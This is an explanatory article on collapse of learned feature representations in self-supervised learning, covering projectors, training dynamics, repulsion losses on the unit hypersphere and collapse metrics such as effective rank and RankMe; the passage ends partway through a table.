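# Collapse of learned representations and repulsion losses on the unit hypersphere

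## What does it mean for learned features to collapse?

Representational collapse is a training failure in which a neural network maps different inputs to feature vectors that are identical, or that vary in far fewer dimensions than are available. A feature vector is a list of numbers, often a few hundred or a few thousand, that a network computes from an input such as a photograph and that later programs use in place of the photograph. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse*, describe collapse as distinct inputs becoming indistinguishable. It is best known from self-supervised learning, where a network learns from data without human labels. One family of remedies scales every vector to length one and adds a loss (a quantity that training is designed to reduce) that pushes the vectors of different inputs apart over the surface of a sphere.

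### From image to embedding

SimCLR, the method that Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, shows the usual arrangement. It takes an image and makes two altered copies by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. The copies form a positive pair, meaning two inputs that should get similar vectors. An encoder f, here a standard image network called ResNet-50, turns each copy x into a vector h = f(x) of 2,048 numbers, the backbone features. A small second network g, the projector, turns h into a shorter vector z = g(h) of 128 numbers, the embedding. The training loss acts on z. After training, the user throws the projector away and keeps the encoder. (Some papers count the projector as part of the encoder, so it pays to check which vector a published number describes.)

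The encoder is then used for downstream tasks, such as sorting photographs by species, and two tests that take little compute estimate how well it will do. A linear probe leaves the encoder frozen and trains only a linear classifier on its features. The classifier computes one weighted sum of the coordinates for each class and predicts the class with the largest sum. k-NN accuracy needs no training. To label a new image, the method finds the k labelled images with the most similar features and takes a vote among their labels. According to *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (Balestriero, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2023), the linear probe is popular partly because a linear classifier can do little by itself, so a high score has to come from the features.

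Training one vector and keeping another greatly improves accuracy. Balestriero and colleagues report that a projector raises SimCLR's linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, from about 50% to 68% in a short training run. Within a single trained network, Chen and colleagues found that h outperformed z by more than 10%.

Their explanation is that the loss rewards giving both copies the same z, so z should lose whatever the alterations change. To test this, they added random rotations to the alterations and trained small classifiers to recover the rotation. The classifiers were right 67.6% of the time from h but only 25.6% from z, where guessing gives 25%. z lost much less information about colour: classifiers using z could still tell whether a copy was in colour or grey 97.4% of the time, compared with 99.3% for h and 80% for guessing.

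The reasons for the projector's success were still unsettled when *Understanding and Improving the Role of Projection Head in Self-Supervised Learning* (2022) appeared. *Guillotine Regularization* (2022) connects that success to an old practice in transfer learning, cutting the last layers off a trained network before using it for something else. On this view, the backbone's features work better than the projector's because the training task differs from the later one. One experiment gives good evidence for this. When positive pairs were formed from images of the same class, which brings the training task close to ImageNet classification, a linear probe performed best on the last projector layer. *Investigating the Benefits of Projection Head for Representation Learning* (2024) adds a theoretical reason. In linear models, contrastive training weights features more unequally with each layer,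 and in non-linear models, a lower layer can hold features that are absent from higher ones.

### A loss that only pulls

Suppose the loss is the squared distance between the two embeddings of a positive pair, averaged over all images. If the copies of one photograph get (0.9, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.3), that photograph contributes 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. If the network instead outputs (0.6, 0.8) for every image, every pair contributes zero. A squared distance cannot be negative, so this constant output minimizes the loss. A network can easily produce it by setting its last layer of weights to zero and keeping only the added constants. An ideal encoder that gave each photograph its own vector, the same for both copies, would also score zero, so the loss does not distinguish it from the constant output.

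This is complete collapse, in which every input gets the same vector. If cat, dog and car are all at (0.6, 0.8), the features can't be used to tell them apart. *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* (Chen and He, 2020) showed that this happens in practice. Its method, SimSiam, combines a pull-only loss, whose lowest possible value is −1, with stop-gradient, which treats one copy's vector as a fixed target during each update. With stop-gradient, a linear probe on ImageNet reached 67.7% accuracy. When Chen and He removed it and changed nothing else, the loss quickly fell to −1, the standard deviation of every output coordinate went to zero, and accuracy was 0.1%, which is chance. They point out that chance accuracy alone would not prove collapse, because a training run that diverges can also end there. The zero standard deviation and minimal loss together show that the features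 collapsed.

### Collapse short of a single point

Features can also vary without using all the dimensions available to them. Take three-dimensional vectors with cat at (1, 0, 0), dog at (0, 1, 0), car at (−1, 0, 0) and tree at (0, −1, 0). All four differ, but the third coordinate is always 0, so the vectors lie in a plane. This is dimensional collapse, which *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (Jing, Vincent and colleagues, 2021) describes as embeddings spanning only a lower-dimensional subspace of the available space.

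The covariance matrix makes this precise. Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, and its other entries show how pairs of coordinates vary together. Its singular values are the variances along a set of perpendicular directions that need not match the original axes, and the sorted list of them is the spectrum. For the four vectors above, the spectrum is 0.5, 0.5, 0. Real features never give an exact zero, so *On the Role of the Projector in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (Manna, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) counts a direction as collapsed when its variance falls below some small threshold. It also requires fewer directions in use than samples, because 100 vectors cannot span a 128-dimensional space however well the training went.

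Redundant coordinates are harder to spot. If four inputs are placed at (−2, −2), (−1, −1), (1, 1) and (2, 2), each coordinate has a variance of 2.5, so checking the coordinates one at a time would reveal no problem. But the second coordinate always equals the first, so all four points lie on one diagonal line. Every entry of the covariance matrix is 2.5, and the spectrum is 5, 0. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees makes the second coordinate zero for every point, so this redundancy is dimensional collapse expressed in different axes. It can also be partial, as with two coordinates that each have variance 1 and have a correlation of 0.9, which give the spectrum 1.9, 0.1.

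High variance and low redundancy are thus separate conditions. *Pretraining the Vision Transformer Using Self-Supervised Methods* (Goulão and Oliveira, 2022) gives the loss for VICReg, a training method that penalizes low variance and redundancy separately. The variance penalty applies when a coordinate's standard deviation is below a threshold. The covariance penalty is the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries of the covariance matrix, divided by the number of coordinates. With a threshold of 1, the four points on the diagonal incur no variance penalty and a covariance penalty of (2.5² + 2.5²)/2 = 6.25.

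Hua, Wang and colleagues (2021) named dimensional collapse in *On Feature Decorrelation in Self-Supervised Learning* and produced both kinds of failure in one experiment. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, with a pull-only loss and 128-dimensional embeddings. They then repeated the training with different layers added at the end of the projector. One rescales each coordinate to variance one over a batch of images, and another also removes the correlations between coordinates.

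| Extra layer | Standard deviation per coordinate | Average correlation (absolute) | Training loss | Linear-probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 35.44% |
| Rescaling | 1.00 | 0.99 | 7.01 | 70.85% |
| Rescaling and decorrelation | 1.00 | 0.00 | 39.04 | 84.41% |

The middle row is the 128-dimensional version of the diagonal line, where every coordinate has full variance but almost all are copies of each other. The training loss does not indicate feature quality here, since it is lowest for the worst features. The top row can reach 35.44% with a constant embedding because the probe reads the backbone features instead. When Hua and colleagues plotted two-dimensional embeddings, the points did fall on a single spot without the extra layer and on a line with rescaling. In two dimensions, removing the correlation raised accuracy by only about 3 points (69.52% to 72.45%),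 compared with more than 13 in 128 dimensions. That is roughly what one would expect if correlation wastes more dimensions in a larger space.

The layer at which collapse occurs matters as much as its extent. Jing and colleagues trained SimCLR, whose loss pushes different images apart, and found that a number of the 128 singular values of its embeddings still dropped to nearly zero. The backbone features, which feed into the projector, did not collapse, but they did when the model was trained without a projector. Manna and colleagues found that removing the projector sharply lowered the spectrum of the encoder's last layer but hardly changed that of the layer before it. Collapse seems to affect mainly the layer the loss acts on, and when a projector is used, that layer is discarded after training.

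### The unit hypersphere

Most methods that push vectors apart first divide each vector by its length, so that (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8). Every vector then lies on the unit hypersphere, the set of all vectors of length one, so the vectors for two inputs can differ only in direction. The unit hypersphere is a circle in two dimensions and the surface of a ball in three.

The similarity of two directions is their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. For vectors u and v of length one it equals the dot product u·v, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. It also fixes the distance between them:

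‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2u·v = 2 − 2 cos(u, v)

Pulling two unit vectors together is the same as raising their cosine similarity, because their squared distance equals 2 minus twice their cosine. The squared distance is 0 for identical vectors, 2 for perpendicular ones and 4 for opposite ones. For example, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have a cosine of 0.6, and their squared distance is 0.4² + 0.8² = 0.8, which equals 2 − 2 × 0.6.

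*Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere* (Wang and Isola, 2020) gives several reasons for scaling vectors to unit length. Without scaling, a network can change a loss built on dot products just by lengthening all its vectors, without changing their directions. Also, a class that forms a tight patch on the sphere can be separated from the rest by a flat cut, so a linear probe can find it. In flat space, no such cut can separate a cluster surrounded by other clusters. Chen and colleagues found that a network trained without scaling did better at its own training task (about 92% against 88%) but worse under a linear probe (57.2% against 64.4%, each at the better settings they tried).

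Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always close to perpendicular, which is not true in three dimensions. The squares of a unit vector's d coordinates sum to 1. If the direction is random, then by symmetry each square averages 1/d and each coordinate averages zero, so each coordinate has standard deviation 1/√d. If we rotate the axes so that one of two random unit vectors is (1, 0, …, 0), their dot product is the first coordinate of the other, so it also has mean zero and standard deviation 1/√d. In three dimensions that standard deviation is 0.58, and nearly any angle is common. In 128 dimensions it is 0.088, which puts most pairs within a few degrees of 90. A cosine of 0.3 is therefore unremarkable in three dimensions but more than three standard deviations from the mean in 128.

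Chen and He checked for collapse by comparing the standard deviation of each output coordinate with 1/√d. They found values close to 1/√d when they used stop-gradient, and concluded that the outputs were scattered over the hypersphere. This result rules out complete collapse, but it doesn't show that the outputs are scattered. For example, scaling the four points on the diagonal to length one leaves only two distinct points, (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, −0.71), but each coordinate still has a standard deviation of 1/√2, or about 0.71.

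Wang and Isola describe good features on the sphere by two properties. Alignment is how close together the vectors of positive pairs lie, and uniformity is how evenly the vectors of all inputs cover the sphere. A constant encoder has perfect alignment and the worst possible uniformity. An encoder that mapped every input, including copies of the same image, to a random point would have good uniformity but poor alignment. A repulsion loss is a training term that improves uniformity by falling as the vectors of different inputs move apart. The contrastive loss, also called InfoNCE, pulls each copy toward its partner and pushes it away from other images by rewarding a high similarity to the partner relative to the similarities with the other images. It divides all similarities by a number called the temperature. At lower temperatures, the nearest of the other images account for more of the push.

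### What collapse costs

If the encoder gives two inputs the same vector, every classifier that reads the vector must give them the same label, regardless of its size or how many labelled examples it has. Losing a direction can also do milder damage. Suppose two images of class A are at (1, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, 1), and two of class B are at (1, −1, −1) and (−1, 1, −1), so the sign of the third coordinate gives the class. If the encoder drops that coordinate, each class occupies two diagonally opposite corners of a square, and no straight line separates them. A curved boundary still could, so the vectors still contain the class information, but a linear probe cannot recover it. If the encoder drops the second coordinate as well, each A image coincides with a B image, and no classifier can separate the classes. Manna and colleagues argue more generally, from Cover's theorem (1965), that vectors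 squeezed into fewer dimensions are less likely to be linearly separable.

A good score on one task does not rule out collapse. *IConE* (2026) notes that a collapsed representation might satisfy a particular probe yet carry limited information. For example, features reduced to a single cat-or-dog direction would distinguish cats from dogs but fail a test on breeds. Losing a direction does no harm, however, if no later task needs it. *iQRL* (Scannell, Kujanpää and colleagues, 2024), which trained simulated robots to move, found that dimensional collapse was not always a problem, though in some of the more complex environments it could prevent the robot from learning the task.

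## Why does training push features towards collapse?

A pull-only loss leads to collapse because a constant output minimizes it. The contrastive loss is high when different images share a vector, so this explanation does not apply to it. But when Jing and colleagues trained SimCLR with this loss on ImageNet, its embeddings collapsed into a lower-dimensional subspace.

Training pushes features towards collapse partly because repulsion acts only within the dimensions that the embeddings already occupy. The contrastive loss depends on the dot products between embeddings, so its gradient for one embedding (the direction in which a small move raises the loss fastest) is a weighted sum of embeddings. If all the embeddings lie in one plane, every push lies in that plane too, so no embedding moves out of it. *Semi-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Orthonormal Prototypes* (2025) describes the extreme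 case, in which all embeddings lie on one line and the gradient is zero. This happens because a push along the line cannot turn a unit vector that already points along it.

This explains why a lost dimension tends to stay lost, but not how training loses it. A network's random initial weights normally use every dimension to some extent. Jing and colleagues analyzed how the weights change during training and derived two mechanisms that remove dimensions in linear networks, where each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix.

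### Augmentation that varies more than the data

Take a network with a single layer, z = Wx, where x is the input and W is the weight matrix. The augmentation (the random alteration that produces the second copy, x′) adds noise to x. Jing and colleagues used a contrastive loss based on squared distances and did not scale the embeddings to length one. They also assumed gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Under these conditions the weights change according to

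dW/dt = WX, where X = Σ₀ − Σ₁

Σ₀ = Σᵢⱼ αᵢⱼ (xᵢ − xⱼ)(xᵢ − xⱼ)ᵀ

Σ₁ = Σᵢ (1 − αᵢᵢ)(xᵢ′ − xᵢ)(xᵢ′ − xᵢ)ᵀ

Σ₀ is a weighted covariance of the differences between images, and Σ₁ is a weighted covariance of the differences between two copies of one image. The weight αᵢⱼ is large when image j lies close to image i in the embedding, so Σ₀ mainly measures how an image differs from its nearest neighbours. The weight αᵢᵢ is large when the two copies of image i lie close together compared with other images.

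X is symmetric, so there is a set of perpendicular directions along which it acts as multiplication by a single number, the eigenvalue for that direction. Suppose that along one of them the weighted data variance is 1 and the weighted augmentation variance is 2. The eigenvalue is 1 − 2 = −1, and the weight w that the network gives to this direction follows dw/dt = −w, so

w(t) = w(0)e⁻ᵗ

A weight that starts at 1 falls to 0.37 at t = 1 and to 0.0067 at t = 5. The variance of the embeddings along this direction is proportional to w², so at t = 5 it is about 0.00005 of its initial value. If the two variances were swapped, the eigenvalue would be +1 and the weight would grow to 148 by t = 5.

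Shrinking this direction lowers the loss, because stretching it would move the two copies of each image apart by more than it would move different images apart. The network does better at its training task by ignoring the direction, even if it contains information useful for a later task.

The theorem assumes that X is fixed, so W(t) = W(0)exp(Xt), and the component of W along any eigenvector of X with a negative eigenvalue decays to zero. Jing and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with a 16 × 16 weight matrix, data that varied equally in all directions and noise in only eight of them. When the noise was strong enough, some singular values of W vanished.

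X changes during real training because the weights α depend on the embeddings. As different images move far apart, αᵢᵢ approaches 1 and both covariances shrink, so the growth in the example would slow long before reaching 148. An eigenvalue could also change sign as the weights change. The theorem therefore shows what happens while augmentation dominates a direction, but not how long that dominance lasts.

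It is also unclear what "strong augmentation" means for a deep network trained on photographs. Jing and colleagues expect the condition to depend on more complicated properties of the augmentation and on the network's capacity. *Your Self-Supervised Projection Head Captures Object Co-Occurrence Statistics* (Aubret, Triesch and Teulière, 2026) gives an example using a million pairs of random crops from ImageNet, with each crop labelled by a trained classifier. Under the usual cropping settings, about 15% of the pairs seemed to show different things, such as a mug in one crop and food in the other. Pulling such a pair together creates pressure to collapse whatever direction separates mugs from food.

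*λ-JEPA Spectral Anti-Collapse Regularization for Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) calls the variation across copies of an image "augmentation thickness" and shows that too much of it hides the differences between images, while too little can remove variation that a later task needs. Weaker augmentation would therefore not necessarily give better features.

### Small directions that grow late

Jing and colleagues' other mechanism does not need strong augmentation. If the data varies more than the augmentation in every direction, all eigenvalues of X are positive, and a single linear layer keeps all its dimensions. But with two layers, z = W₂W₁x, the embeddings z can still vary much less in some directions than in others.

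Any matrix can be split into a rotation, a stretch along perpendicular axes and another rotation (either rotation may include a reflection). The amounts of stretch are its singular values. Jing and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the two layers align during training: the axes along which W₁ delivers its output come to match the axes along which W₂ stretches its input. Each singular value σ₁ of the first layer then pairs with one singular value σ₂ of the second, and the pair evolves by itself:

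dσ₁/dt = σ₁σ₂²c

dσ₂/dt = σ₂σ₁²c

Here c is the strength of X along the direction in question, and it is positive. If the two layers start with equal values σ and c stays at 1, both equations become dσ/dt = σ³, which has the solution

σ(t) = σ(0) / √(1 − 2σ(0)²t)

A direction that starts at σ = 0.5 reaches 2.24 by t = 1.9, while one that starts at 0.1 reaches only 0.102, so the ratio between them rises from 5 to 22. The embedding passes through both layers, so its variance along each direction is proportional to σ⁴ (for inputs with equal variance). The ratio of the variances therefore rises from 625 to about 230,000, and the smaller direction would look collapsed on a plot of the spectrum.

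Singular values in a single layer also grow in proportion to themselves, but with c = 1 both directions would be multiplied by e¹·⁹, or about 6.7, and their ratio would stay at 5. The ratio grows in the two-layer network because the growth rate of each singular value also depends on the square of its partner, so a direction that is small in both layers grows at a much lower percentage rate.

This result is weaker than the one for strong augmentation, where the weight decays to zero. Here the small direction is still growing but is behind the others. Jing and colleagues conclude that the covariance matrix of the embeddings becomes low-rank, which is somewhat stronger than the equations support. In their simulation, the lowest few singular values stayed much smaller than the rest.

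The alignment proof also requires X to have only positive eigenvalues throughout training and the singular values within each layer to be distinct. It assumes that the weights grow without limit, which may not hold if X shrinks as the embeddings separate. The worked example has the same weakness. Its larger singular value would become infinite at t = 2, so the example is best read as a description of early training.

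Jing and colleagues studied networks beyond two linear layers only in simulation. In networks of 16 × 16 matrices, adding layers caused more dimensions to collapse. Inserting ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, between the layers led to a similar collapse.

Do the late directions ever catch up? Simon, Knutins and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stepwise Nature of Self-Supervised Learning*, found that they can. They solved a linear model trained with a simplified version of Barlow Twins, a loss that makes each embedding coordinate agree between the two copies while removing correlations between coordinates. When the weights start small, each direction stays near zero until a critical time and then quickly rises to its full size. The critical time is

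τ = −ln(s²γ) / 8γ

where s is the direction's initial singular value and γ measures how strongly the two copies agree along it. With s = 0.001, a direction with γ = 1 appears at about t = 1.7 and one with γ = 0.1 at about t = 20. The embeddings gain one dimension at a time, and they end at full rank if there are enough directions with positive γ.

Simon and colleagues saw the same steps when they trained a ResNet-50 with SimCLR's loss from small initial weights. With ordinary initial weights the steps were less clean, but the singular values still split into one band that had grown and another that hadn't. If dimensions appear in steps, a spectrum with values near zero may come from a network whose training stopped before the later dimensions appeared. The ImageNet spectrum that Jing and colleagues published comes from the end of a run of 100 passes through the data, so it doesn't show whether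 a missing dimension was permanently lost or would have appeared later.

Unlike Jing and colleagues' account, this model produces the lag with a single linear layer, and Simon and colleagues attribute the lag to the loss instead of to depth. The model also differs on the effect of strong augmentation. A direction shrinks to zero only if γ is negative, meaning that the two copies tend to fall on opposite sides of zero. Independent noise in the two copies averages out of γ, so noise alone would not remove a direction, however strong it was. Collapse from strong augmentation therefore seems to depend on the loss.

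### What the projector takes over

SimCLR's backbone features collapse when the loss is applied to them directly, and adding a projector largely prevents this. Jing and colleagues tested which property of the projector matters by training SimCLR on ImageNet for 100 epochs with each of several kinds of projector, then running a linear probe on the backbone features.

| Projector during training | Linear-probe accuracy |
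|---|---|
| None | 51.5% |
| Linear, all singular values fixed at 1 | 52.2% |
| Linear, diagonal, trained | 60.2% |
| Linear, trained | 61.1% |
| Linear, low-rank, fixed | 62.3% |
| DirectCLR (equivalent to a fixed, diagonal, low-rank projector) | 62.7% |
| Nonlinear, two layers, trained | 66.5% |

A linear projector with all its singular values fixed at 1 can rotate the features but cannot shrink any direction, so it cannot collapse in place of the backbone. It improved accuracy by only 0.7 points. An unrestricted linear projector improved it by 9.6 points, and one that was low-rank from the start did slightly better. These results support the idea that a linear projector helps by being low-rank, which keeps the loss from acting directly on some directions of the backbone features.

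The alignment result explains why a diagonal projector did about as well as a full one (60.2% against 61.1%). If the last backbone layer rotates to match the projector that follows it, the projector's own rotation is redundant and only its singular values matter. A diagonal matrix can set these values because it stretches each coordinate separately.

DirectCLR builds on these findings by removing the projector. It applies the contrastive loss to a fixed block of the 2,048 backbone coordinates and leaves the others out of the loss. The omitted coordinates still contain a good deal of information, since a linear probe reached 62.7% when it read the whole vector but only 47.9% when it read the chosen block alone.

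Jing and colleagues explain this by the structure of the ResNet, whose last block computes a nonlinear function of a vector h and adds h to the result. During training, the error signal starts in the chosen coordinates but spreads to every coordinate of h as it passes back through the nonlinear function. Because the block then adds h to its output, the features learned in h also reach the omitted coordinates. The chosen coordinates have to stay the same throughout training. When Jing and colleagues picked random coordinates at each step, accuracy fell to 43.0%, which is worse than SimCLR without a projector.

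Under this explanation, the last block of the backbone acts as a nonlinear projector, so DirectCLR's 62.7% does not show that a network can do without one. Jing and colleagues acknowledge that their theory cannot fully explain why a nonlinear projector prevents collapse. The theory covers only linear layers, while the best projector in the table is nonlinear and beats DirectCLR by 3.8 points.

Even for a linear projector, the theory explains only part of the effect. In the two-layer example, let W₁ be the last layer of the backbone and W₂ the projector. The lagging direction is small in both. At t = 1.9, the variances of the two directions differ by a factor of about 480 in the backbone features and about 230,000 in the embedding. The backbone spectrum is therefore still very uneven, whereas SimCLR's backbone features showed no such collapse when there was a projector.

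Manna and colleagues tested a related explanation, that collapse occurs because some weights in the last layer shrink to almost zero. They added a penalty that keeps the singular values of that layer close to 1. For SimCLR without a projector, this raised k-NN accuracy on CIFAR-100 (small images in 100 classes) from 52.8% to 53.1%. With a projector and no penalty, accuracy was 56.3%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 84.5% with neither, 85.1% with only the penalty and 86.1% with only the projector. The penalty raised the singular values of the features, but it improved accuracy less than a tenth as much as the projector did on CIFAR-100 and about a third as much on CIFAR-10. Differences this small may partly be noise, but they suggest that the projector does more than keep the last layer's weights from vanishing.

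They also tried to reproduce a low-rank projector's effect by permanently setting some of the encoder's 512 output coordinates to zero. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 ranged from 49.4% to 52.5%, depending on how many coordinates they left free, which is no better than plain SimCLR without a projector. So restricting the output is not enough by itself to reproduce the projector's effect.

Their mathematical analysis, which is again linear, shows why the cause is hard to identify from a spectrum. A direction can have almost no variance because the last layer's weights along it are tiny, because that layer reads directions that the previous layer suppresses, or because the incoming features hardly vary there. Each of these produces the same near-zero singular value. Manna and colleagues leave the cause of collapse to future work.

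### Nonlinear networks

Tian (2022), in *Understanding the Role of Nonlinearity in Training Dynamics of Contrastive Learning*, studied a single layer in which each unit's weight vector has length one. No weight vector can shrink to zero, but units can still collapse by becoming redundant. In the linear case, all units converge to the direction with the largest eigenvalue, no matter how many units there are. With ReLU, the training objective can have many local optima. For example, if the data consists of several categories along perpendicular directions, each of those directions can be a local optimum. Units with different starting weights can then settle on different patterns, and a wider layer is more likely to find them all.

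Tian's result is compatible with Jing and colleagues' simulation, even though ReLU made little difference there. Tian shows that nonlinearity makes diverse features possible, but not that a small network is guaranteed to find them. The simulated networks were only 16 units wide and had no constraint on the length of their weights.

*The Geometry of Projection Heads* (Chaudhry, 2026) gives the most detailed recent theory of the projector. It proves that if training tends to shrink any direction the loss does not need, a linear projector of rank k eventually reduces the backbone features to at most k dimensions. A nonlinear projector does not impose this limit, because it can flatten different directions in different parts of the feature space. The theorem is consistent with the advantage of nonlinear projectors in Jing and colleagues' table. It does not fit DirectCLR, whose fixed low-rank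 projector did not collapse the backbone's spectrum, but the nonlinear last block and the h added to its output may explain the difference.

Chaudhry also found that, in a SimCLR network trained on CIFAR-10, a nonlinear projector made the spread of the vectors for rotated copies of an image about 22 times smaller. The projector had more output coordinates than the backbone (2,048 against 512), so a loss of coordinates does not explain the reduction. Distances between copies of one image shrank by a factor of 4.8, and distances between classes by 3.9. As in Chen and colleagues' experiments, a linear probe did better on the backbone features than on the embedding (52.3% against 37.6%). This looks like a nonlinear counterpart of collapse from strong augmentation, confined mostly to the projector.

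Some information, however, becomes easier to read inside the projector before the final layer loses it. Aubret and colleagues compared how similar a network's features are for two kinds of object with how often those objects appear together in photographs. For MoCo v3, a contrastive method, the agreement was 1.5 in the backbone and 13.7 in an early part of the projector, on a scale where 100 is perfect. The last layer of a projector tended to do badly on this measure.

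Chaudhry also proves that a collapsed state is generally unstable if the projector uses a smooth nonlinear function such as Swish. The loss then curves downwards in at least one direction, so a small disturbance grows. Linear and ReLU projectors lack this curvature. To test this, Chaudhry started networks close to collapse and trained them with SimSiam's pull-only loss. With Swish, the variance of the features recovered just as the downward curvature appeared. The network stayed close to collapse when it used ReLU and small training steps. Many successful systems do use ReLU, and Chaudhry attributes their escape from collapse to larger training steps and to layers that rescale the features. The theorem also assumes that the gradient does not vanish near the collapsed state, so it explains methods without negative pairs better than it explains SimCLR.

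Contrastive training also has collapsed states. Calder and Lee (2025), in *Dynamics Over Landscape*, prove that the contrastive loss is stationary at certain symmetric arrangements in which all images fall onto a small number of points. They also argue that these arrangements are local minima, but their calculation moves all the images at a point together, so it does not rule out escape by splitting a point into several. Repulsion between different images would favour such a split.

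If such states exist, the loss alone cannot explain why training usually avoids them, so Calder and Lee study the training process. An update that moves one image's features also moves those of other images. Under a specific assumption about how augmentation connects images, they prove that clusters separate once this influence is sufficiently stronger within clusters than between them. In experiments on shapes, photographs, text and the solutions of differential equations, this contrast rose sharply before the clusters separated. They do not explain why training produces this rise.

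All the derivations that use gradient flow also ignore the size of the training steps. *Semi-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Orthonormal Prototypes* simulated 50 points that repelled each other in 50 dimensions. With a learning rate of 1, the repulsion made the points overshoot and collapse onto a single line, where the gradient is zero. The simulation moved the points directly instead of training a network, but it shows that stronger repulsion does not always make collapse less likely.

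*Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2026) tracked how many directions the features used during training, averaged over five runs. The number stayed low in networks trained only to pull copies together. It started higher in networks trained with a contrastive loss but did not stay steady. Adding an explicit penalty against collapse generally kept the number stable, except in one setup where the pull was so much stronger than the penalty that the number still settled low.

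## How are collapse and uniformity measured?

The usual checks for collapse reduce a sample of feature vectors to one or two numbers, without using labels. Some use the spectrum and others use the distances between vectors, so they can give conflicting results for the same network.

### Effective rank

A plot of the spectrum shows dimensional collapse directly, but a single number makes it easier to compare many runs. The ordinary rank is a poor choice because it counts every singular value above zero, however small. According to *SADL* (2026), training rarely produces a rank of exactly zero, and more often a spectrum concentrated in a few directions or vectors that hardly vary.

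Effective rank gives small singular values less weight. Divide each singular value by the sum of all of them to get its share pᵢ, then take the exponential of the entropy of the shares:

effective rank = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

If k directions have equal shares and the rest have none, the effective rank is exactly k. Suppose four singular values have shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. The large share adds 0.030 to the entropy and each small one adds 0.046, for a total of 0.168, so the effective rank is e^0.168, or about 1.18, while the ordinary rank is 4. *Drive vs. Decay* (2026) uses the term "soft collapse" for features like these, which formally have full rank but effectively few dimensions.

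The maximum effective rank is the number of dimensions or the number of samples, whichever is smaller. A more serious limitation is that effective rank does not change when all the vectors shrink towards their average by the same factor. A network that maps every image into one tiny, round cloud can have full effective rank even though it is close to complete collapse. *SADL* therefore reports the scale of the features, their mean cosine and the prediction error alongside effective rank.

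### RankMe

RankMe (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) applies the same formula to the singular values of the matrix whose rows are the embeddings, instead of those of the covariance matrix. If the embeddings average to zero, these singular values are proportional to the square roots of the variances, so a single high-variance direction dominates less. In the example above, the square roots have shares of about 0.77, 0.08, 0.08 and 0.08, and RankMe is 2.23, compared with 1.18 from the covariance matrix.

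The gap can be much larger. Wang (2026), in *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, computed both numbers for a middle layer of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model with 1,024 features per layer. The effective rank of the covariance matrix was 1.06 and RankMe was 120. A single direction carried 99.5% of the variance, which is common in healthy language models, so the 1.06 was not a sign of collapse. Scaling every vector to the same length raised the effective rank to 309.

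RankMe also does not subtract the average vector first. This usually makes little difference, but it can reverse a trend. When Wang trained the model with too high a learning rate, the version with the average subtracted fell in all three runs, while RankMe rose in two. A published effective rank is hard to interpret unless the paper specifies which singular values it used and whether it subtracted the average.

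Garrido and colleagues justify RankMe by the limits of a linear probe on low-rank features. The rank of the probe's outputs is at most one more than the rank of its inputs, and the extra one comes from the constant the probe adds. Low-rank features therefore limit how well the probe can fit many classes, though the benefit of more rank levels off once the rank exceeds the number of classes.

Garrido and colleagues calculated RankMe from the embeddings of 25,600 images and used it to predict the accuracy of the backbone features. This worked because the embeddings and the features improved together in their experiments. For a given training method, runs with a higher RankMe generally did better, but the best VICReg run on a dataset of car models did not have the highest rank. They conclude that high rank is necessary but not sufficient, and they advise comparing RankMe only between runs of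 the same method.

### Mean pairwise cosine

The mean cosine similarity over all pairs of N vectors is

c̄ = 2/(N(N − 1)) · Σᵢ﹤ⱼ cos(zᵢ, zⱼ)

The mean cosine similarity between vectors is 1 at complete collapse and close to 0 when the vectors cover the sphere evenly. For a large sample of unit vectors, it is almost exactly the squared length of their average, so it shows only whether the vectors share a common direction. If half of the vectors are at one point and half are at the opposite point, the mean cosine is zero because the average is zero, even though the vectors use a single dimension. Wang and Isola point out that the same problem arises in training, since every distribution with an average of zero minimizes the mean dot product.

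The spread of the cosines helps distinguish these cases. Their standard deviation is about 1 for the two opposite points, where every cosine is 1 or −1, but only 1/√d for random directions. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) tracks the mean, standard deviation and 95th percentile of the cosines, using 2,048 vectors.

### Local intrinsic dimension

All the measures so far describe the whole cloud of vectors at once. Local intrinsic dimension describes the neighbourhood of a single vector, by how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. If the vectors lie along a line, doubling the radius doubles the number of neighbours. On a flat sheet it quadruples. If F(r) is the fraction of vectors within distance r, the local intrinsic dimension is the limit of

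r·F′(r) / F(r)

as r goes to zero. When F(r) is proportional to rᵐ, this equals m.

*LDReg* (Huang, Campello and colleagues, 2024) estimates local intrinsic dimensionality from a point's k nearest neighbours as μ/(w − μ), where μ is their average distance from the point and w is the distance to the farthest of them. Points spread evenly over a flat disc of radius 1 are on average 2/3 from its centre, so the estimate there is (2/3)/(1 − 2/3) = 2.

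Features can fill the space globally and still collapse locally. Points spread evenly around a circle have the same variance in both directions, so their effective rank is 2, but their local dimension is 1. The difference can be far greater in a larger space. One example is the curve with coordinates cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ and so on up to cos 128θ, sin 128θ, all divided by √128. It lies on the unit hypersphere in 256 dimensions and has an effective rank of 256. If all of a network's outputs lay on this curve, they would encode only one number about each image, the angle θ.

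Huang and colleagues found a milder version of this in real networks. They compared SimCLR, SimCLR with better settings, and BYOL, which has no repulsion loss and trains a network to predict the output of a slowly updated copy of itself. All three used a ResNet-50 with 2,048 features.

| Method | Effective rank | Local dimension | Local dimension with LDReg |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 470 | 18.8 | 20.0 |
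| SimCLR, tuned | 526 | 24.9 | 26.1 |
| BYOL | 584 | 15.9 | 22.3 |

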